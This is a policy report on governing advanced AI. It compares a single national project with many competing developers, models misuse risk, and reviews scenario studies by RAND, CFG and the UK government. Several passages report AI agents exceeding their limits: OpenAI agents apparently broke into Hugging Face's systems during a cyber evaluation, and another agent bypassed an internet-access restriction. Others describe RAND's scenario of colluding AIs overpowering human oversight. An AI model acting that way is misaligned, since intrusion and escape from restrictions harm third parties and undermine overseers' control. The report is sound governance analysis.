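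The disagreement depends largely on how likely AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose centralising reduced the risk of takeover by a quarter but raised the risk of dictatorship by 5 percentage points, and that both outcomes were equally bad. If the takeover risk were 8 per cent, centralising would lower it by only 2 points and do more harm than good, but if it were 40 per cent, centralising would lower it by 10 points and be worthwhile. Both sides could therefore agree on how centralising affects each risk and still disagree about whether to do it.

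Other replies question whether a national project would be well run. One commenter expected Donald Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a government that could not manage one project would probably also regulate several projects badly.

Another commenter argued that centralising would slow AI progress enormously, citing nuclear fusion, where public funding concentrated on one type of reactor. Others blamed fusion's slow progress on materials and electronics that did not yet exist. People who mainly fear losing to China would object to a delay in AI progress, while those who want more time for safety research would welcome it.

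### Who can refuse whom

Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the choice between one project and several. A practical way to compare designs is to ask who can refuse an instruction and what happens to them if they do.

In a national project, the head of government can usually stop the managers by dismissing them or withdrawing funds. It is much less clear who can stop the head of government. A legislature can cut the budget, but only if it knows what the project is doing, and secrecy rules may keep most members uninformed. Staff can resign, though the project may need fewer of them as its AI improves.

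Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting such a project to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and to safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers could then leave a company that treated them badly. But the companies would depend on the project for the next model, and a later government could end the arrangement. Competition between independent developers is harder to end, because each has its own reason to keep selling.

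A multilateral body would give other governments a formal vote. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote in its council, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory could copy the voting rule more easily than the publication rule, since publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make it available to anyone.

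The votes would also matter less if one member hosted the data centres. Suppose six of ten members must approve each large training run, and the United States supplies the chips and the site. Five members could vote to block a run, but the American government could take over the site and continue without them. Their veto would be more reliable if the data centres were in several countries and no country's share was enough to train a frontier model.

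The case for merging American and Chinese projects is stronger in one respect than the case for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate its own companies but no authority can regulate both countries. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the two governments would agree to a merger. Commenters added that members of a joint project could pass what they learned to secret national projects, and that one member might try to seize control if they quarrelled. One commenter suggested starting with a few projects and admitting the rest of the world later.

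With several licensed developers, a public body would have to approve each significantly more capable model before it was trained. One commenter thought this was close enough to centralisation to be called that. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training. Their distinction is useful because a licensing body can forbid a training run but has no frontier model of its own to misuse. Developers can also take the licensing body to court, and if it shuts one down, the others still operate.

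Outside evaluators strengthen this design only if someone must act on their findings. If a developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and may release the model regardless of the findings, the evaluator can only advise. An evaluator can in effect refuse a licence that depends on its report, and it then needs money and access that the developer can't withdraw.

| Design | Who can stop the developer | Who can stop the authority in charge |
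|---|---|---|
| National project | The head of government | The legislature and courts, if they are informed |
| CERN-type body | A majority of member states | Other members on paper, but perhaps not the host state |
| Licensed developers | The licensing body, relying on evaluators | Courts, the legislature and the developers themselves |

The last design gives the most people the power to refuse, but it is the most exposed to lobbying and does the least to limit racing. One developer could still build a large lead over the others. One countermeasure Davidson and Hadshar suggest is to require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more operations. If it grew tenfold a year, this rule would keep rivals within about a year of the leader.

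### Control in practice in 2026

The United States had only a handful of frontier developers in 2026, so that year is a limited test of whether having few developers leads to good control. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He judged that only financial and physical limits constrained them.

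In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of the agents' cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An inspector would have had few companies to question, but OpenAI's own monitoring had not given a timely warning.

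OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another of its agents got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

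These pauses are some evidence for having few developers, since one company's decision stopped a substantial part of frontier development. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as safe enough to resume, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after the September incident.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor can report a failure but has no legal power to stop a release. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its legal powers will determine whether it can refuse a developer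 anything. Putting an intelligence chief in charge also brings the government and the developers closer together.

The American restrictions on overseas data centres are binding, but they apply to Chinese companies' access to compute and leave American companies to make their own decisions about training.

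## Governing AI when many actors have it

If thousands of organisations can run a near-frontier model on their own machines, no developer or government can shut down every copy. Supporters of wide access see this as protection against abuse of power. Critics worry about what the most dangerous users would do, and whether the state could cope with them.

### The case for wide access

The main political argument for decentralised AI is that nobody can easily dominate people who have equally good tools. A group planning an AI-enabled coup would lose the advantage of exclusive access, because its opponents could use similar models to uncover the plan. The argument also requires that many people have compute, because a ministry that runs a million copies of a model at once can do far more than a newspaper that runs ten copies of the same model.

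The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls a world unipolar if one authority controls the most powerful AI, and multipolar if many people, institutions and AI systems share power. It argues that the authority in a unipolar world could make its own values permanent, that the contest to lead such a world would favour ruthless people, and that rivals who expected a takeover might attack first. It also points out that concentrated power has historically gone with totalitarian rule. This is true, but in those periods few private groups could hope to kill millions of people. The post lists dangers of a multipolar world, including widespread access to weapons and repeated attempts to seize control, and it claims only that such worlds deserve more study.

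Wide access also lets more people look for faults. After many releases, the public found problems that the developer's testers had missed, and according to the post, a single organisation would probably spend less on such testing than a whole ecosystem would. However, while a developer can correct a hosted model for all its users at once, it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

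Defenders also gain tools when many actors have AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) argues that export controls and ethical pledges can't keep up with a technology so easy to copy. It recommends "defensive AI", which learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to deviations such as card fraud or malicious DNA designs. If only a few companies had such systems, every hospital and bank would depend on those companies for protection.

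Finally, communities can adapt AI to their own needs. Kryś and colleagues note that people hold large amounts of private data, such as conversations and records from cars, which they hesitate to give to AI companies. Some training methods leave the data with its owner, so a group of hospitals could improve an open model's performance in a minority language without handing over patient records. This is a good reason to publish useful models, but not necessarily the newest ones, since a year-old model may be enough for the hospitals.

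In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. This means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, so that people can protect themselves without a central authority deciding who is dangerous. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend. On this view, wide access is safe only as far as defence keeps ahead of attack. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that the world might need a way to cut available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, which leaves some room for central control.

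### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose that N actors have a dangerous capability, and that each causes a disaster in a given year with probability p. If they are independent, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Number of actors | Yearly risk if p is 1 in 10,000 | Yearly risk if p is 1 in a million |
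|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 10 per cent |

A group of actors can be very dangerous even if each one is safe enough on its own. For 10,000 actors to pose the same combined yearly risk as 100, each has to be 100 times safer.

Real actors are not independent, because they use similar models and face similar obstacles. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain kind of attack is feasible at all. If it is, each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and if it isn't, nobody can cause one. Each actor's overall probability is still 1 in 10,000, but the yearly risk of at least one disaster from 10,000 actors is now 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they were independent. The expected number of disasters is one a year in both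 cases, but here, if the attack is feasible, about ten would be expected in the same year.

Most people with access will never try to cause a disaster, and most who try will fail. If 20 of 10,000 actors want to cause one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent. Reducing the number of actors to 100 would then help only if it excluded some of those 20. Screening users may therefore matter more than limiting their number, but nobody can screen the users of a model that anyone can download.

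The chance of success also depends on defence. If access grows tenfold while better defences cut p to a tenth, the risk hardly changes. Concentration is not necessarily safer, either. A single project with a 2 per cent yearly chance of seizing power would be more dangerous than 100 actors with a combined yearly risk of 1 per cent, if the outcomes were equally bad.

### Attack and defence in cyber and in biology

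In cybersecurity, AI helps attackers and defenders find the same software flaws. Which side benefits more depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the fix. Defenders have some advantages. A company can test its own program before release and often has better access to the code than attackers do, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a precedent in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools of defence. But a transition can go badly, as it did on the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds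 brought down major shopping sites. An attacker can adopt a new tool immediately, while an organisation may have to change its procedures first.

In a hypothetical case, a new model can find a software flaw in two days. The software's maker takes another ten days to write a repair, and a careful customer installs it within 30 days. If defenders get the model 120 days before attackers do, this customer is safe by day 42. A hospital that takes 200 days to install repairs is safe only on day 212. Attackers can find the flaw on day 122, so the hospital is exposed for 90 days. Even if AI let the maker find and repair the flaw instantly, the hospital would be safe only 12 days sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want public investment in testing and repair for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are poorly defended today.

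Engineers can also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* offers seL4, a small operating-system core, as a model. Each component in seL4 can reach only the parts of the system it has explicit permission to use, and mathematical proofs confirm the separation. Vehicles using seL4 withstood a challenge by DARPA, the American military's research agency. However, rebuilding older systems this way would take many years.

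The human body can't be patched like software, so defenders against a biological attack have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker. Once an attack has succeeded, the attacker therefore has a larger advantage in biology than in cyber.

Before the attack, though, the attacker's task is harder because they need materials, equipment and practical skill, and other people can watch for some attempts to get them. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. A release rule that is sensible for software flaws may still be reckless for biology, because a few months' head start lets many companies repair their software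 but is far too short to prepare for a new pandemic.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of how much AI helps with the practical steps. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received no training in the laboratory methods and had to work out for themselves how to complete tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus common in gene therapy.

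The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells. At this task, 69 per cent of people succeeded with it and 55 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

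The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI made a difference. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of people without AI to complete the core tasks, and 40 per cent of those with it. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for these people, tasks and models. The trial could not test whether an effect would carry over to a complete attack. If it did, the yearly risk in the earlier example with 20 determined attackers would rise from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent with an effect of 1.4, and to 5 per cent with an effect of 2.6.

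In the study, the AI often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the group with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Later models could be accurate enough to avoid these errors, and an assistant that watched the work through a camera might remove other obstacles. Unlike a real attacker, however, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

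Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. By late 2026 the leading models are more than a year newer than most of those in the trial, and we can't tell from the trial how much more they would help. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to recognise a wrong answer and ask the right follow-up question. A larger trial with current models and participants with several levels of experience would be much more informative than another written test, since AI already does very well on those.

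### The time left to adapt

AI capabilities that first appear at the frontier usually become common later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that advanced AI could make terrible attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, that society isn't ready, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

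Her reason is the access effect, which means that more people can reach any fixed capability as training gets cheaper. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Chip export controls can still slow rivals at the frontier, but they can't stop someone from running a model with last year's capabilities on a few chips in a basement.

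Toner would use the buffer to prepare. Before attackers got a new cyber capability, governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, and software companies could build the capability into defensive products. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these ideas as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

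Several of these projects would take longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones. Toner describes two ways to lengthen this buffer: predicting a capability before it reaches the frontier, and delaying its spread. Suppose tests show that a capability will reach the frontier in 12 months, and open models follow six months later. Defenders then have 18 months to prepare. If their programme takes 24 months, they are exposed for six months unless developers delay open versions by that long.

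Early warnings can be wrong. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of this. The trial that summer found only modest help. Still, a premature warning mostly costs money, and disease monitoring is useful even without AI-assisted attacks.

The buffer could also disappear without warning if a new technique made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

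### Resilience or restriction

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommended also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Kapoor and Narayanan go further, arguing that resilience should be the main defence against catastrophic misuse, a position they first set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025).

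Critics of restriction object that it relies on a single barrier. If one discovery made training much cheaper, the barrier would fail, and a society that had relied on it would have no other protection. These critics also expect controls to escalate. To keep a capability from spreading, a government might begin by restricting chips, then license models, and finally decide what researchers may publish.

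Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is: whether it acts before there is evidence of harm, whether it burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and whether it bypasses normal democratic procedures. By this standard, they regard chip export controls as modest. They think testing before release could be worthwhile if it gives defenders more time, but consider restrictions on open models much more serious. As a warning, they cite the US government's past limits on exports of encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

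The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its new capabilities surprise even its developers. He thinks this can justify government rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Unexpected capabilities also make resilience harder, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against an unknown threat. They strengthen the case for testing models before release, and for general precautions such as backups and disease monitoring.

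The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a more basic disagreement. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and says that calculations about what AI can't do would not apply to the resulting models. If so, a defence that took three years to build might be obsolete before it was finished. If progress stays slow enough for institutions to keep up, Kapoor and Narayanan have the better argument. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their policies may be right for the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that the West can't risk slowing its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. Someone who expects very fast progress can therefore still support resilience.

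Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires a kind of government action that the United States has been bad at. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of local bodies have to act on what they learn. A president can restrict a few companies much more quickly. This is a serious weakness in their case, because resilience measures can't protect anyone if they aren't funded. Their approach also leaves hospitals and taxpayers to pay much of the cost of risks that AI companies help to create. A temporary restriction is easiest to defend when the government has already funded the work that the extra months are meant to allow.

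### What wide access does to the state

When many people can use AI, the state has more work to do even if nobody attempts a catastrophe. Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit appeals a week and has just enough staff to decide them. AI makes appeals so easy to write that 8,000 arrive each week, but it makes the officials only four times as fast, so the backlog grows by 4,000 a week. The office could charge a fee, which would deter poor people with good claims, or let AI decide appeals without an official.

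Fraud may also grow. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect AGI to help people create false identities and financial arrangements that ordinary checks can't penetrate. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also do so much that officials would find society harder to understand.

The same technology can make public services cheaper and fairer. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the American tax authority, which audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software. A better system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But software can't make up for an agency that doesn't act on the results. In a field study they cite, a model identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed they did not exist, yet the tax department followed up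 slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

Rules aimed at large data centres also lose some of their effectiveness. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud providers, a practice they call compute structuring. If four providers each handled a quarter of a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, each would see only 5 × 10²⁴. To detect this, they would have to share information about their customers. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, even if developers hide nothing. If better methods cut the operations needed for a capability to a third every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ today will take 10²⁵ next year.

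Stopping a dangerous model would be harder too. Authorities still have some control over a model after its weights are published, because running it for many users takes specialised chips, most of them in data centres that authorities can find. If a network of small private computers could do the same work without a central operator, authorities would have no one they could order to shut the model down. Kryś and colleagues point out that developers of decentralised AI have recognised this problem but have no clear solution.

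### A state neither too strong nor too weak

Bullock and colleagues take their account of free societies from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of failure. One is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. The other is the despotic Leviathan, which is strong enough to suppress its society. A free society needs a capable state and citizens who can restrain it. The state and its citizens both keep trying to gain power, so the balance between them is never settled.

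AGI could upset the balance of power between government and society in either direction. If private groups adopt it faster than the government does, they may become impossible to govern. If the government adopts it without safeguards, it can watch everyone at little cost. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock describes this as a question of how fast governments should adopt AI themselves.

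One of these failures can also lead to the other. If a small group used AI to attack a city's water supply, frightened voters might accept monitoring of every computer. Wide access would then have produced the powerful central authority it was supposed to prevent. This is one reason for supporters of wide access to care about defence before anything terrible happens.

Cheap monitoring can be oppressive even when it only enforces existing laws. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty crossings. The software had learned this from human drivers, whom the police usually don't punish for it. If cameras and AI caught every minor offence like this, laws that are tolerable now would become harsh, and legislators would have to rewrite many of them.

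Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing their other information, and public bodies in which human officials keep real oversight of AI. Their framework helps people notice when a measure against one danger may increase the other. But it is less helpful for deciding how much surveillance is too much, because it gives no way to measure where the corridor ends, and the right balance differs between countries.

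### Harm without a bad actor

People could lose influence over their society without anyone attacking it. Suppose several delivery companies use AI to plan their work and pay people to review its decisions. Each company has costs of 100, including 3 for the reviewers, and charges 102. One company dismisses its reviewers and lowers its price to 100, which raises its profit from 2 to 3. A competitor that matches the price and keeps its reviewers makes no profit. The other companies dismiss their reviewers too, although every company might have preferred that all of them keep their reviewers, and further competition may reduce everyone's profit to what it was before.

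A law requiring human review would solve this for companies in one country, if the state could enforce it. An informal agreement might also work among three companies, but not among thousands. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls such situations multipolar traps and suggests AI could help people escape them. Personal AI systems could find and negotiate agreements among many parties, and programs that can read each other's code could verify that each will do what was agreed. The companies could then commit to human review together. This idea is attractive but mostly untested, and people would have to depend on some AI systems to limit their dependence on others.

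Governments face similar pressure. Bullock and colleagues argue that if AI does most administrative work better and more cheaply, agencies would practically have to hand it over in order to govern well. Officials would become supervisors, but an official who has to review 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

AI could also change voting. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could represent them on questions they have no time to study. They think it would be reasonable to use a twin that reflected its owner's interests in 99 per cent of cases. If the mistakes were unrelated, most would cancel out in a large vote. But twins built on the same model might all misjudge the same question, and citizens who had stopped following politics would be less likely to notice.

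Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this kind of process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Each decision to rely on AI may be sensible and easy to reverse, but reversing all of them becomes very hard once competitors, customers and public offices have adapted. Wide access gives people some protection, since a tenant with a good AI can challenge a landlord's contract or a wrong tax bill. But wide access doesn't restore the bargaining power workers lose when AI can replace them.

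## What published scenarios say about centralisation

No economy or government has run on AGI, so several organisations have written scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures that planners can test decisions against. The best-known sets come from RAND, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the UK's Government Office for Science. They all treat the concentration of AI development as a major uncertainty, and none estimates how likely its scenarios are.

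### RAND's eight futures

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and ask who would gain power from it. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and tested the drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The eight final scenarios differ in whether several actors race closely to build AGI or a single actor leads, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development.

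| | Strengthens the United States | Strengthens its adversaries | Weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and China reaches rough parity with the United States. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but both countries evade it. In Authoritarian Advantage, China's rulers use AGI for surveillance and for the honest advice that dictators seldom get from subordinates, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling behind permanently and might threaten Taiwan with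 force.

Multilateral Coalition and The New '90s both assume that people can keep AGI under control, and the United States comes out ahead in both. They differ in whether AI favours attackers. In Multilateral Coalition, AI favours neither attack nor defence, so governments can let companies deploy it widely, which helps society defend itself against cyberattacks. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of development and decides not to let the technology spread.

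The scenarios also differ in how much the United States needs its allies. In the coalition scenario, the United States depends on them because no single country controls the chip supply chain, and a quarrel among them could let rivals obtain the hardware. In The New '90s the United States is far more self-reliant. Foreign developers build AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use, and Washington decides who gets access.

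The Multilateral Coalition scenario also requires that AGI earn enough for private companies to keep investing, and that being first bring a lasting advantage. Pavel and colleagues concede that a country that follows quickly might gain just as much as the first.

In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to build. Export controls fail, and powerful models spread through open release or theft. States lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals with equally good tools, and have to deal with many disruptions at once. Some of these actors take more risks than the leading developers, and their systems malfunction or damage infrastructure.

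In the AGI Coup scenario, there are only a few rich developers, and people lose power to the AI itself. This could happen only if capable AIs pursued goals that conflict with human interests, human oversight failed to stop them, and the AIs cooperated and could together overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how the takeover would happen. They cite early research suggesting that language models can collude, but their scenario assumes collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has demonstrated.

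The number of developers explains less of the difference between these two scenarios than the table suggests. Companies and states also race each other in The AGI Coup, although the table lists that scenario in the row where one actor leads. People could lose control of colluding AIs even in a world with a hundred developers, and they might keep control in a world with three.

### What the RAND table leaves open

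Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development, and many of their interviewees also considered it critical. The table itself does not support that conclusion, because it lists every outcome once for several developers and once for a single leader. In the table, who gains power therefore depends on the other assumptions, such as the cost of training, the balance between attack and defence, and whether AI stays under control.

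Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not independent. Cheaper training would allow more actors to build AGI and make it harder for the United States to dominate. Conversely, governments that see each other as rivals may restrict chip exports, which would reduce the number of developers. Some of the eight futures are therefore probably much less likely than others, although each gets one cell. Pavel and colleagues also deliberately chose extreme outcomes, because even an unlikely catastrophe can deserve preparation. They warn that interviewing mainly AI experts may have made them focus too much on technical factors.

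The outcomes also measure relative national power, not human welfare. A future in which AGI made everyone much richer but left the balance of power unchanged would fit none of the four columns. The interviews began with a shorter list of scenarios. One of these, a "New Renaissance" in which AGI develops under strict controls and brings unprecedented scientific progress, is not among the final eight.

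Even the rows are sometimes hard to apply. Multilateral Coalition starts with developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan, but by the end the allies have restricted their rivals' access to chips and widened the technology gap. If the allies act together, they are then a small coalition well ahead of everyone else, which is centralised development under both RAND's definition and this report's.

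### From 512 combinations to ten endings

CFG used morphological analysis. In this method, researchers list the possible states of each important factor, write down every combination, and discard those that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. CFG's team first identified 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that were as independent of one another as possible. For example, it dropped public backlash because a backlash would mainly act through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because they largely depend on how autonomous AI becomes.

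CFG turned the nine factors into yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do the safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method that keeps AI aligned with its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
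- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched large projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed on binding limits?

Nine questions with two possible answers each give 512 combinations. Excluding one pair of answers to two of the questions removes a quarter of these, because the other seven can still have any answers. CFG describes four exclusions, three of them pairs and one a set of three answers, which together would still leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped similar combinations into about ten stories, judged which of them policymakers most needed to see, and revised the stories after feedback from 20 experts. Listing the combinations made the search more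 thorough, but most of the selection relied on judgement.

The exclusions also make dramatic futures a larger share of the set. Two of the exclusions apply only where AI has not sped up AI research threefold, because CFG considers alignment less pressing and an arms race unrealistic without that speed-up. Automated AI research therefore features in 168 of the remaining 210 combinations (80%), compared with half of the original 512.

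The thresholds affect what counts as centralised. By CFG's definition, a developer with an eleven-month lead is not a clear front-runner, even though it could do 33 months of ordinary work in that time if its AI tripled the speed of its research. The threshold for a powerful open-weight model is also high, at 10²⁷ training operations. CFG assumed that the largest training run of 2024, for Grok 3, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, so no model had reached the threshold by then. DeepSeek V3 used about 300 times less than the threshold. An open model could therefore be close to the frontier without counting as powerful, and this becomes more likely as training gets more efficient.

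CFG rules out a clear front-runner if the United States is less than a year ahead of China and there is no treaty. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, but it also excludes a future that CFG may not have intended to exclude, in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone. The United States would then also be "less than a year ahead" of China. RAND considered Chinese dominance important enough for its own scenario.

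A more serious omission is that CFG deliberately left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered these futures unlikely. The resulting scenarios are reasonable for a government that wants to test its defences, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to permit open release, because they include the harm from misuse but not the case where open release does not lead to large-scale misuse.

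### One training run, two endings

The five scenarios in the finished set are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* guides readers through them with questions about whether AI progress is gradual or fast, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, investment dries up, and smaller models adapted to particular languages and communities flourish. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, using five times as much compute as any earlier public model. The ending depends on whether the attempt succeeds.

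If the training run disappoints, the result is "A bright winter". AI shares crash and many startups fail, but open models keep prices low and most people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, though large companies and essential services have good defences. By 2029 AI is cheap, widely available and fairly ordinary.

If the run succeeds, the result is "Decentralised mayhem". Four months later, another company releases an open-weight model that rivals FrontierAI's. The model has safeguards against malicious changes, but by December 2027 a research collective has found a way around them. Hackers then attack shops, logistics networks and local governments on a huge scale. The United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and small businesses have to buy protection from developers of closed models.

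Open models are widely available in both endings, so openness alone does not determine how well things go. In the second ending, the models are more capable, and many potential victims of attacks ignore warnings to improve their security. The attacks also lead back towards concentration, because they give governments a reason to ban open publication and bring closed developers new customers.

In Big AI, development becomes concentrated more directly. Computing power becomes the main constraint on progress, deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models, and investors demand closed systems. In one ending, AI agents produce growth but leave many workers behind. In the other, "Silicon blackmail", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

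Plateau predicted that progress would level off by late 2026. Its prediction that coding agents would become routine in software teams looks sound, but neither Epoch's index nor the flagship releases of 2026 showed any sign of a slowdown. A slowdown could still come later, but "A bright winter" depends on one, so it is weak support for wide access if AI continues to advance quickly.

### How the UK chose its five futures

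The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used a similar method with fewer factors. In 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts to identify five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It described two plausible extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then tested every extreme against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

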